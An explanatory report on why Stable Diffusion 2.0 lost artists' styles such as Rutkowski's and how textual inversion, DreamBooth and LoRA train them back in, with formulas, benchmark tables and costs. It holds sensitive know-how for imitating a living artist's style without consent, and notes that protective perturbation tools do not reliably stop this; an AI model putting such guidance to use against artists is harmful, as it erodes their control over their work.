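# What it takes to restore an artist's style to an open image model with LoRA or textual inversion

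## What Stable Diffusion 2.0 stopped doing, and why

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate pictures from short text descriptions, called prompts. The start-up Stability AI and several partners released the first version in August 2022, and anyone could download it free and run it without content restrictions, as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* noted. Many users added an artist's name to their prompts to get pictures resembling that artist's work. The favourite was probably Greg Rutkowski, a digital painter whose name had become shorthand for high-quality fantasy pictures, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Adding his name no longer worked in version 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022.

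Users had the model on their own machines, so they could train a style back in from a few pictures. The two main methods were textual inversion, which learns a new word for the style without changing the model, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights. If either method takes little computing power and effort, an artist gains little protection when a developer leaves their style out. But the work involved depends on what exactly is missing from the model, and finding that out requires knowing how the model turns words into pictures.

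### How a latent diffusion model works

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It consists of an autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoiser.

One half of the autoencoder compresses a picture into a small array of numbers, called the latent, and the other half expands a latent back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 2 the latent has an eighth of the picture's height and width, and four channels where the picture has three colours. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, becomes an array of 16,384, which is 48 times smaller. Compression saves computation, because a model working on raw pixels has to process all the data in an image, most of which describes detail that people barely notice.

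The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the rest of the model. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used an encoder already trained for another purpose and kept it frozen.

The denoiser does the drawing. It starts from random noise in the shape of a latent and removes a little of the noise at each step, until the autoencoder can expand the result into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 2 it is a U-Net, a type of image-processing network, with 865 million parameters. The prompt influences it through an operation known as cross-attention:

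Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q (the queries) is the half-finished image multiplied by a matrix of learned weights, K and V (the keys and values) are the text vectors multiplied by two other such matrices, and d is the number of entries in a query vector. The better the query at one spot in the image matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to that spot. An artist's name can therefore affect the picture only through the vectors the text encoder produces for it.

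Training teaches the denoiser to recognise noise. The training program takes a captioned picture, compresses it, adds a known amount of noise, and has the denoiser estimate the noise from the spoiled latent and the caption. It then adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, smaller:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

- ε is the noise that the program added, drawn at random from a normal distribution.
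- t is the time step, a whole number between 1 and some maximum T, also drawn at random. A higher t means more noise.
- z_t is the noisy latent. If z is the clean latent, then z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, where α_t shrinks and σ_t grows as t rises.
- c is the list of vectors that the text encoder produces from the caption.
- ε_θ is the denoiser, θ stands for all its weights, and ε_θ(z_t, t, c) is its estimate of the noise.
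- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate.
- E is the average over all the training pictures, noise samples and time steps.

(The version of Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of 768 by 768 pixels has a slightly different target, a fixed mixture of the noise and the clean latent. The principle is the same.)

This formula partly explains why a model can imitate some artists by name and not others. A caption lowers the loss only if it helps to predict the picture. If a name appears in the captions of hundreds of pictures with a common look, the denoiser can lower the loss by connecting the name with that look. A name that appears only a few times among hundreds of millions of captions has little effect on the average loss, unless its vectors already resemble those of words the denoiser has learned to use.

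Pretraining, the first large training run, takes a lot of computation. Stability AI trained the base model of version 2.0 from scratch for 550,000 steps on 256-by-256-pixel images, then for another 850,000 steps at 512 by 512. *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2* (O'Connor, 2022) put the company's total at more than a million GPU-hours on A100 processors. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.

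### What open weights allow

A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters, run the model and train it further. Stability AI published version 2's weights under the CreativeML Open RAIL++-M licence. In *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company said it had worked to make the model run on a single GPU.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block an artist's name in prompts at any time, but it gives up that control if it publishes the weights. Its decisions about data and training then take effect only at release, and users who dislike a new version can keep the old one. A user quoted in The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) gave others this reason not to panic.

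Open weights also let users fine-tune the model, which means computing the training loss on pictures they choose and changing the model to reduce it. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, but it starts from a working model and uses far fewer images. Users need neither permission nor the original training data. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, presented this as the purpose of the release, comparing the model to a pizza base on which people could put their own toppings.

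### The release of November 2022

When Stability AI announced version 2.0 on 24 November 2022, it described larger pictures, a new text encoder and a filter that had removed adult images from the training data, but did not mention artists. Users soon found that prompts with Rutkowski's name no longer produced pictures much like Rutkowski's, and they complained on Reddit and the company's Discord server that Stability AI had "nerfed" the model. Rutkowski had earlier told Forbes that the flood of generated pictures under that name was "terrifying".

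Many users assumed that the company had deleted artists' work to avoid lawsuits. Mostaque, its founder, told The Verge that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here," but did not answer the question about lawsuits. On Discord, he blamed the text encoder. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2 replaced it with OpenCLIP from LAION, which had also assembled the training images. In a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque wrote that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not, so anyone who wanted them would need to fine-tune them back in.

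The text encoder strongly affects style through the vectors it gives the denoiser. CLIP's training pulls the vector for a caption towards the vector for the matching picture, so a name that often accompanies fantasy paintings ends up close to other words for fantasy paintings. A denoiser that receives such vectors can reproduce much of the artist's style even if its own training data contain few of the artist's pictures. According to LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14*, OpenCLIP learned from the English part of LAION's own collection. If a name was rare there, the encoder would have placed it poorly and the denoiser would have seen it rarely too, so neither could compensate for the other.

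The explanation is plausible and fits the fact that both versions' denoisers were trained on LAION's images, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company could count the artists in it, and Mostaque was presumably inferring their presence from the model's behavior. O'Connor repeated the explanation. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, cited O'Connor when they suggested that the encoder explains why versions 1.5 and 2.1 differ in how many images of an artist they need to imitate that artist. They also tested five releases from the version 1 series, all with CLIP, and got almost identical results on pictures of politicians. But those releases also share their training data, so the similarity could come from either the data or the encoder.

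### Two common errors

Some press reports say that Stability AI removed Rutkowski's work from the training data, which contradicts Mostaque. Meyer (2022) got it right within a week of the release, in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, for Fortune. *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, in The Algorithmic Bridge, claimed instead that the company had kept the pictures but deleted famous modern artists' names from the labels. The filters that Stability AI described for the denoiser's data were based on adult content and a score for visual appeal, not on names. Either filter could still have removed some artists' pictures by accident, which would be consistent with Mostaque's wording ("no specific filtering").

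Some artists' names still worked in Stable Diffusion 2.0, which did not block them. The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that the names of all other artists, living or dead, had stopped working as Rutkowski's had, and Artnet News reported that users could no longer specify an artist by name at all. Both were wrong. Verma and colleagues found that version 2.1 still imitates artists by name if its pretraining data contain roughly 200 or more images of their work, a figure they call the imitation threshold. They measured 2.1, and 2.0 may have done somewhat worse, but the two have the same text encoder. So the names that failed were mostly those of artists with little work in LAION's collection, a group that includes many living illustrators and very few old masters.

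### What version 2.1 changed

Two weeks later the company released a revision, described in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The adult-content filter had been too strict and had removed a great many harmless pictures, especially of people. The filter uses a classifier that estimates how likely each image is to be unsafe, and for 2.0 the company had kept only images that scored below 0.1. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the new model, Stability AI trained 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old setting and then for 155,000 steps with the limit raised to 0.98, which excludes only images the classifier is almost certain are unsafe.

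Stability AI announced that many old prompts worked again in 2.1 and that it was much better than 2.0 at "various incredible art styles". The company had an interest in praising its new release, but if the claim is even partly true, it complicates Mostaque's account, because 2.1 kept the same encoder, OpenCLIP. Any improvement in art styles must have come from the additional pictures and training, so the strict filter was probably responsible for some of what users had lost.

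It does not seem to have been the main problem for Rutkowski. O'Connor generated pictures with Rutkowski's name in versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 under identical settings, and 1.5 remained clearly the best. O'Connor judged only a handful of pictures by eye and did not present the comparison as rigorous, but the difference was large and matches what users were reporting.

### Three ways a style can be missing

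"The model can't do this style" may describe any of three situations, and restoring the style takes a different amount of work in each.

**The artist's name does not produce the style.** The denoiser can produce the style, but the vectors for the artist's name do not lead to it. One sign of this is that O'Connor got stylised pictures from version 2.0 by listing qualities of the image without naming an artist, although they were not as good as those from 1.5. In this case, textual inversion can restore the style by finding vectors that do lead to it, without changing the denoiser.

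**The pretraining data held too few examples.** The denoiser has learned plenty about painting, and perhaps about fantasy painting, but not how this artist handles light, edges and colour. Descriptions of the style then produce generic images in the right genre. Better vectors can only get as close to the style as the denoiser's existing range allows, so the restorer has to change that range by training weights, usually with LoRA. Users later made a LoRA for Rutkowski.

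**The pretraining data held no art of that kind.** The clearest case is a model trained only on photographs. Anyone restoring a style to it has to teach it brushwork, flattened space and invented colour as well as the artist's own habits. Researchers have built such a model to find out whether this can work and, if so, whether it takes far more pictures.

These cases can overlap. Rutkowski in version 2.0 probably falls between the first two, because his name no longer produced useful vectors and the training data may never have included many of his pictures. A user can't tell which case applies from a single failed prompt. Textual inversion is a fairly good test because it leaves the denoiser unchanged, so if it recovers the style, the denoiser could already produce it.

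### Artists' names in later open models

The effect of artists' names has risen and fallen across models released since version 2. For *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) generated pictures from the same prompts with and without the names of 110 artists. In SDXL, Stability AI's successor to version 2, the names had a strong effect, only somewhat weaker than in version 1.5. The effect was stronger in short prompts than in long ones, where other words also influence the picture. In two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the names often had little or no effect, even in the simplest prompts, so Su and colleagues left both models out of their main dataset. They thought that the developers might have filtered the training data, and that a description of the style might still work. Both suggestions are guesses, and tests with prompts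 cannot show what the developers did to the captions.

Artists' names can also disappear from captions unintentionally. Developers now often have a vision-language model write new captions for their training images, because the text that accompanies pictures on the web is short and unreliable. The new caption may describe a painting at length without naming the painter, so the picture stays in the training data but is no longer linked to the artist's name.

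The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes something close to this for Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba. At one stage of training, the developers divided their data into images with the original web captions, images with machine-written captions, and images with a combination of both. They kept the web captions partly because these contain real-world knowledge that machine-written ones often lack, such as the names of plants and cartoon characters. That passage does not mention artists, although the developers' image collection included paintings and digital art. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image models, adds that Qwen-Image's captioning process records "Image Style" in its own field. The survey does not specify whether that field ever contains an artist's name or only a term such as "watercolour".

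The same survey covers Z-Image, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its captioning model transcribes any lettering in the image before writing the caption, so a legible signature could in principle end up in the caption. This is speculation, and the survey's description doesn't show how artists' names are handled in general. With these newer models, a user who wants a particular style has to experiment, first prompting with the artist's name, then describing the style, and then training on a few of the artist's pictures.

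## How textual inversion learns a new word for a style

A model may be able to paint in a style but have no word that prompts the model to use it. Textual inversion adds such a word. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method three months before Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out.

The text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. Several layers of computation then adjust each vector according to the others, so that "bank" has a different vector beside "river" than beside "money", and the denoiser receives the result. Textual inversion adds one row to the table for the new word and leaves everything else unchanged.

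### The procedure

1. The user chooses a placeholder, a string that the encoder doesn't already know. Gal and colleagues write it as S∗.
2. The program gives S∗ a starting vector, copied from an ordinary word that roughly describes the target. For objects this was a word such as "cat" or "sculpture". Baker (2024), in *BRAT*, started artists' styles from the word "art".
3. The program picks one of the training pictures and pairs it with a neutral prompt. For an object the prompt is something like "a photo of S∗", and for a style "a painting in the style of S∗".
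4. It adds noise to the picture and has the denoiser estimate that noise, as in pretraining.
5. The program traces the error back through the denoiser and the text encoder to find which small change to the vector of S∗ would reduce it. It makes that change and starts again with another picture, prompt and dose of noise.

The objective is the usual loss with a different unknown:

v∗ = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y, v))‖²

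In this formula, v is the vector for the placeholder, y is the neutral prompt around it, and c(y, v) is what the text encoder produces from the two. "Argmin" means the value of v that makes the average error smallest. Pretraining optimizes θ, the denoiser's weights, whereas textual inversion keeps θ and the encoder's weights fixed and optimizes only v. Afterwards, the user can put S∗ in any prompt as a trigger word.

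The formula has no term for style. The loss falls whenever the vector helps to predict the training pictures, so the vector also picks up their subjects and layout. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DreamStyler*, trained on a painting with a seated audience using only the prompt "a painting in S∗ style", and the model then put audiences into unrelated scenes. They largely fixed this by describing the painting's contents in the training prompt, so that ordinary words covered the people and furniture and the new word captured mostly the style.

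### What Gal and colleagues did

Gal and colleagues used a latent diffusion model by Rombach and colleagues that predates Stable Diffusion. It has 1.4 billion parameters and a BERT-type text encoder, and its developers pretrained it on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. For each concept, Gal and colleagues trained on 3 to 5 pictures for 5,000 steps, with a batch size of 4, on two V100 GPUs. In such a run, the denoiser processes each picture thousands of times, with different noise each time.

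Learning one concept took roughly two hours, or about four GPU-hours on V100s, which Gal and colleagues listed as a limitation of the method. According to a note in the paper's published code (rinongal, 2022), a later change cut memory use and training time by about 55%. If the two-hour figure refers to the older code, the same run would now take about one hour.

Textual inversion learns only a single small vector, but training isn't especially quick, because every step runs the whole denoiser and then backpropagates through both it and the text encoder. Ahn and colleagues measured 620 seconds for textual inversion and 300 for DreamBooth, a method that retrains the denoiser itself, when each processed one picture at a time on an A100. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) reports 2,400 seconds for textual inversion and 1,284 for DreamBooth. Textual inversion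 also tends to need more steps. *Stylebreeder* (2024) used the settings recommended for each method, training textual inversion for 3,000 steps and a combination of LoRA and DreamBooth for 800.

The original paper's evidence for styles is a set of pictures. Gal and colleagues learned one word from works by Qinni and another from works by David Revoy, both digital artists, and showed new scenes in each style. They judged the likeness by eye. They also chose the best of 16 candidates for each prompt, so the examples show what a patient user could get rather than the typical result. The paper's numerical scores don't cover style. Those scores and a survey with 1,200 responses used prompts such as "a photo of S∗" and measured how well the method reproduced a concept and placed it in new settings.

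Gal and colleagues called the styles "unknown", but they did not report whether LAION-400M contained work by either artist, so the pictures don't show whether the model learned a style or only gained a word for one it had already seen. They also warned of the use that concerns artists, in which someone trains on an artist's pictures without consent instead of paying for the work.

### The size of a learned word

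The length of the vector depends on the text encoder. At 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes.

| Model | Numbers in one word | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 768 | 3,072 bytes (3 KB) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | 1,024 | 4,096 bytes (4 KB) |
| SDXL, which has two text encoders | 768 + 1,280 | 8,192 bytes (8 KB) |

In version 2, then, the method learns one number for about every 845,000 in the U-Net.

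The files that people share are often larger. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of an embedding (the usual name for a learned word) for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as around 30 KB, against more than 5 GB for a model retrained with DreamBooth. Thirty kilobytes is room for about ten vectors, most likely because many users train several vectors for one trigger word, which the program inserts into the prompt side by side. The paper also states that one word in Stable Diffusion has 1,280 numbers, but that is the width in the older model that Gal and colleagues used, and doesn't fit version 1.5. Some users also upload files left over from training. Eidria's repository *textual_inversion_v2* takes up 10.3 GB because it includes checkpoints, the snapshots that a training program saves along the way.

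### The limit set by a frozen model

The matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values stay frozen, so a new word can only steer the model toward what those matrices and the later layers can already express. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* that the quality of the pictures from their own version of the method depends on the capabilities of the underlying model.

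The range is still wider than that of ordinary prompts, because a learned vector can lie anywhere in the space, including where no real word lies. Kim and colleagues found that learned vectors often had a length above 20, while the vectors of the model's own vocabulary have a length of about 0.4. So the method can capture looks that nobody has managed to describe in words, provided the denoiser can produce them.

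Textual inversion should therefore do poorly on styles the model never learned. A direct test would apply it to artists with known numbers of pictures in the pretraining data, such as those Verma and colleagues counted, and see at what number it starts to fail. The published comparisons don't sort styles by this number, so they test the prediction only indirectly.

### Comparisons with methods that train weights

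Ahn and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for painting. They collected 32 images in various styles, most of them from WikiArt, trained each method on one image at a time, and generated pictures from 40 prompts. The prompt score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the style score measures how closely its texture matches the reference image. They also collected 333 votes from 37 people on which picture was best. Custom Diffusion trains only part of the denoiser, and InST is a variant of textual inversion that uses a small network to compute the vector from the painting.

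| Method | Prompt score | Style score | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 24.11 | 26.84 | 2.1% |
| DreamBooth | 22.48 | 25.20 | 3.9% |
| Custom Diffusion | 21.43 | 33.45 | 4.8% |
| InST | 27.05 | 23.97 | 1.8% |
| DreamStyler | 26.40 | 28.74 | 82.9% |

Training weights does not always work better than textual inversion when there is only one image. Textual inversion scored slightly higher than DreamBooth on both measures, but well below Custom Diffusion on style. The difference in votes between the older methods was small, at 2.1% and 3.9%, or about seven votes and thirteen. The weight-training methods also tended to overfit, meaning the model starts to reproduce the training picture and ignore the prompt. This happened at different points for different styles, so a user would have to inspect intermediate results to catch it. Textual inversion had the milder fault of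 not matching the style closely enough.

With five images, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion became much better at following prompts, because several paintings together show which features belong to the style and which belong to a single scene. Textual inversion improved little. This result favours training the model's weights when someone has only a handful of an artist's works, which is the normal case. LoRA also trains weights, but far fewer than DreamBooth. The finding probably applies to LoRA too, although Ahn and colleagues did not include it.

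Most of this evidence comes from the inventors of competing methods, so their numbers deserve some suspicion. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Inversion-Based Style Transfer with Diffusion Models* that their method, InST, beat textual inversion on likeness to the painting, by 78.92 to 68.84. In their tests, textual inversion trained on one painting took about ten times as many iterations as InST, and lost the style when they added other words to the prompt. But in the table above, which comes from a different team using a different measure, InST scores lower on style than textual inversion. Sohn, Ruiz and colleagues (2023) reported in *StyleDrop* that their method beat both textual inversion and DreamBooth, but it is built on Muse, another Google model, so the base model differs as well as the method.

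*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), a source with less at stake, also describes textual inversion as able to mimic unknown styles. The paper tests tools that slightly alter an artist's pictures to spoil this kind of training. But it adds that the developers of one such tool, Glaze, regard fine-tuning the model's weights as the strongest way to copy a style.

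### Is the denoiser or the vector to blame?

Ahn and colleagues attribute textual inversion's weak style scores to the limited capacity of a single vector. When they divided the denoising steps into six stages and learned a separate vector for each, with the denoiser still frozen, the style score rose from 25.23 to 29.86. The denoiser could probably already paint these styles, since a model trained on web images has probably seen many of the WikiArt paintings.

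The vectors are separate because the denoiser needs different information at different times. Daras and Dimakis (2022) explain in *Multiresolution Textual Inversion* that when the picture is almost pure noise, the text has to determine the subject and the main colours. Near the end, those are already visible, and only hints about texture are useful. An ordinary learned word has to provide both kinds of information with the same numbers.

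Baker found a similar gain for living artists' work, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one picture from each of sixteen artists on the website DeviantArt. Style similarity was 0.569 with one vector and 0.763 with ten vectors for successive stages. Part of that gain may be copying, because each style came from a single picture and the model followed prompts badly in both cases.

Gal and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit from using two or three vectors together. The likeness stayed about the same, and the concept became harder to place in new scenes. However, they scored general resemblance, and such a score can miss brushwork.

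Textual inversion can show that the denoiser is already able to produce a style, but a failure doesn't prove the style is missing, because one vector may have been too little to describe it.

### Use on Stable Diffusion 2.x

The blogger minimaxir tried textual inversion on version 2.0 within about a week of its release and found that it worked as before, except that every embedding made for version 1 needed retraining. The new encoder has its own table of longer word vectors, so the old embeddings don't work with it. *DiffuGen* (2023) notes that embeddings do carry over between models derived from the same base. One made for 2.0 should therefore load in 2.1, which has the same encoder.

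minimaxir retrained a popular style word that imitates the look of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. In one test, adding this word to a prompt for a forest by Salvador Dalí wiped out Dalí's style. A learned word can evidently drown out an artist's name that does work.

Other users soon shared styles for 2.0:

- ShadoWxShinigamI, in *Textual Inversion Embedding For SD 2.0 (768)*, made a paper-cut style with 106 captioned images, 8 vectors and 150 steps.
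- For the look of V-Ray, a program for rendering 3D scenes, ShadoWxShinigamI used 44 images, 6 vectors and 500 steps, and called the result "definitely not perfect" and slightly soft.
- A cyberpunk style after Midjourney took 40 images and 1,000 steps, and ShadoWxShinigamI was delighted with it.
- *2d pixel art (beta) embedding for SD 2.0 768px* offers a pixel-art style from 70 images. Its maker planned a new version with 128 or 256.
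- *Textual inversion embedding for SD2.0 and 768-v-ema.ckpt* turns simple prompts into landscape paintings. Its training pictures contained no people, but according to its maker it can also work for them.

These users worked with far more pictures than the 3 to 5 in the original paper. Their descriptions show little more than that the method ran on 2.0 and that they were pleased with it, because none of them measured likeness. None of the five names an artist as its target. They copy a genre, a technique or another generator's output, all of which the denoiser is more likely to have learned than one illustrator's habits.

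*Automating Computational Design with Generative AI* (2023) describes using textual inversion on version 2.1 to learn a word for each of several styles of computer-generated design. In early trials, textual inversion trained fastest of the three methods considered, with equally good results. The researchers again judged the images by eye, and claimed only "reasonable similarity" for every style on simple prompts.

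Kim and colleagues tested four improved forms of textual inversion on 2.1, using objects rather than styles. The better a method captured the object's likeness, the less closely its images followed the prompt. The method with the highest likeness score, 0.565, had a prompt score of 0.517, while the one with the lowest, 0.238, had a prompt score of 0.663. Gal and colleagues had found the same trade-off on their older model.

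### Later models

Newer models make the method harder to use, mostly because of their text encoders. SDXL has two text encoders, so a new word needs two vectors. Kim and colleagues trained ordinary textual inversion on SDXL in about seven minutes on one A6000 GPU. The images scored well for likeness to the object, at 0.561, but only 0.292 for following the prompt. For example, a prompt for a dog in a Santa hat might produce the right dog with no hat.

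They traced this to overly long learned vectors. The encoder adds a small signal to each vector to mark the word's position in the prompt, but this signal is negligible next to a very long vector. Each layer then makes a correction of limited size, which barely changes a long vector's direction, so the new word's vector picks up almost no information from the words around it. Shortening the vector after training helped with prompts but reduced the likeness. When Kim and colleagues instead fixed the length at the vocabulary's average and learned only the direction, the prompt score on SDXL rose to 0.522 and likeness fell to 0.450. They also applied both versions to styles but gave no scores. Ordinary textual inversion often left out the subject or missed the style when used to combine a learned subject with a learned style.

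Many recent models read prompts with a large language model instead of CLIP. This doesn't in itself prevent textual inversion from working, but results conflict. Baker tried it on PixArt, whose text encoder has 4.3 billion parameters, and gave up because training converged extremely slowly. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 connected to the language model Llama-2-7B often failed to learn the concept at all. But Kim and colleagues got usable results in about 30 minutes on SANA 1.5, which uses the language model Gemma as its encoder. Likeness was 0.480 and the prompt score was 0.621, a better balance than on SDXL.

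Baker's results also show that style depends heavily on the encoder. Replacing CLIP with a mid-sized T5 encoder and an adapter, while leaving the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 unchanged, cut the style similarity for the sixteen artists from 0.569 to 0.283, though the images followed the prompt more closely. The adapter may be responsible for some of the loss. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the two models on which artists' names often have little effect, both combine CLIP with a large T5 encoder, so a failed textual inversion on either would be weak evidence that the denoiser can't produce the style.

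## How LoRA adds a style through a small set of weights

If a base model can't reproduce a style, the user has to change the denoiser's weights. The most direct way is full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight and produces a complete new model for each style. For Stable Diffusion, each model file is typically several gigabytes, according to Machine Learning Mastery's *Using LoRA in Stable Diffusion*.

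LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and stores only a compact description of how to change them. LoRA users took much of their training recipe from DreamBooth, which fully fine-tunes a model on a very small set of pictures.

### DreamBooth

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train a model to draw one particular dog or backpack from 3 to 5 photographs. Every photograph gets the same prompt, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for an identifier. The class noun, here "dog", connects the new subject to what the model has already learned about dogs. In a test on Google's Imagen, likeness to the subject was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none.

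The identifier should have as little existing meaning for the model as possible. With an ordinary word such as "special", training must first undo the word's meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" has a similar problem because the text encoder may split it into single letters, which also have strong associations in the model. Ruiz and colleagues therefore searched the encoder's vocabulary for rare tokens.

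Adjusting every weight had two side effects. The model slowly forgot what other dogs look like, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift, and its pictures of the new dog became less varied, often repeating the poses in the photographs. To counter both, they had the original model draw up to about a thousand ordinary dogs and trained on these along with the photographs. In the notation used earlier, the loss becomes:

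L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² + λ E ‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t′, t′, c′)‖²

The first term is the usual loss on the user's pictures. The second is the same loss on the model's own pictures with the plain prompt "a dog", and λ sets its weight. On Imagen, adding the second term reduced the resemblance between random dogs and the trained dog from 0.664 to 0.493. It also slightly reduced likeness to the subject, from 0.712 to 0.684.

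In a survey comparing pictures of objects and pets, people judged DreamBooth's picture the better likeness in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion's in 22%. When Ahn and colleagues trained both methods on a single painting, they performed almost equally, so DreamBooth's advantage doesn't necessarily extend to styles.

Full fine-tuning also needs a lot of memory. Training programs usually use an optimiser called Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss) and of the gradient squared. With the weight and its current gradient, that makes four numbers per weight. For the 865 million weights of Stable Diffusion 2's U-Net, they take up 13.8 GB at 32-bit precision, not counting the intermediate results of the computation.

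### The low-rank update

Hu, Shen and colleagues developed LoRA at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021). Their main example was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so every fully fine-tuned copy takes up 350 GB. They suspected that adapting a model to a new task requires a much simpler change than one would expect from its number of weights.

A typical layer multiplies its input x, a list of d_in numbers, by a matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. Full fine-tuning adds another matrix of the same size to W and is free to choose every number in it. LoRA builds the added matrix from two thin ones:

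W′ = W + α·B·A

- A has k rows and d_in columns.
- B has d_out rows and k columns.
- k is the rank, a small number that the user chooses.
- α is a multiplier for the strength of the change. It has nothing to do with the α_t in the noise formula.

Writing a_i for the rows of A and b_i for the columns of B shows what the restriction means. The change in the layer's output is

α·B·A·x = α · Σ b_i (a_i · x), with i running from 1 to k.

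Each product a_i · x is a single number that measures how strongly the input contains some pattern, and b_i is the adjustment the layer makes in response. At rank 8, a layer can learn only eight such responses, but they can be any eight. This seems to suit a style, if a style consists of a few habits applied to everything in the picture. That is an intuition, and Hu and colleagues tested only language tasks. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, in layers 12,288 numbers wide.

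Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is then zero, so the first training step starts from the unmodified base model. If both matrices started at zero, their gradients would also be zero and neither matrix would ever change. Training updates only A and B, while W stays frozen.

Training programs usually divide the "alpha" setting by the rank to get the multiplier, as Hu and colleagues do, so an alpha of 16 at rank 16 gives a multiplier of 1. Doubling the rank in a copied recipe without changing alpha therefore halves the multiplier.

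### What the restriction saves

Matrix A holds k·d_in numbers and matrix B holds d_out·k, where k is the rank, so LoRA trains k(d_in + d_out) numbers for the layer instead of d_in·d_out. A layer of 1,280 by 1,280, a common size in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, has 1,638,400 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × 2,560 = 20,480 numbers, 1.25% as many.

| Numbers for one layer | Full fine-tuning | LoRA at rank 8 |
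|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 1,638,400 | 1,658,880 |
| Gradients | 1,638,400 | 20,480 |
| Adam's running averages | 3,276,800 | 40,960 |
| Numbers in the saved file | 1,638,400 | 20,480 |

At 16-bit precision, this layer takes up 3.3 MB in a saved model and 41 KB in a LoRA file. Memory use falls less sharply, to about 26% of the original, because the frozen weights must stay in memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also explains that the saving comes from the gradients and averages. Hu and colleagues measured a similar drop in training memory on GPT-3, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank 4 and only two matrices adapted per attention layer, the saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

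The percentage rises with the rank. For the same layer, it is 20% at rank 128 and 100% at rank 640, where LoRA trains as many numbers as full fine-tuning. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) found ranks from 2 to 384 on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, with 16 and 32 the most common.

LoRA saves more memory than time, because every training step still runs the whole denoiser, as in textual inversion. On GPT-3, training with LoRA was 25% faster than full fine-tuning. A programmer known as cloneofsimo was the first to try LoRA on Stable Diffusion, according to *LoRA Support in Diffusers* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software for running them. The programmer's *Low-rank Adaptation for Fast Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* advertised training twice as fast as DreamBooth and files of 1 to 6 MB. Hugging Face then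 released its own training scripts, which He (2023) reported in *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning* less than three months after Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out.

People load a finished LoRA alongside the base model and can turn α up or down. They can also add α·B·A to W permanently, and the model then runs as fast as it did without the LoRA.

It is less clear how much quality LoRA loses compared with full fine-tuning. On a set of language tests, Hu and colleagues got an average of 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, so they saw no loss. For images, Black Forest Labs, the German company that develops the FLUX models, recommends full fine-tuning for the best quality and LoRA for styles. Its guide, *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, gives no measurements to support this advice.

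### A style run from start to finish

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] Training Example* documents one complete run, which taught an open model from the FLUX.2 series a painterly graphic style with bold shapes, deep shadows and few colours. The 27 training pictures came from an older FLUX model combined with various illustration LoRAs. This style may have been easier for the new model to learn than that of an illustrator whose style no FLUX model had ever produced, so the example is better as a guide to the procedure than as evidence that the procedure can restore any style.

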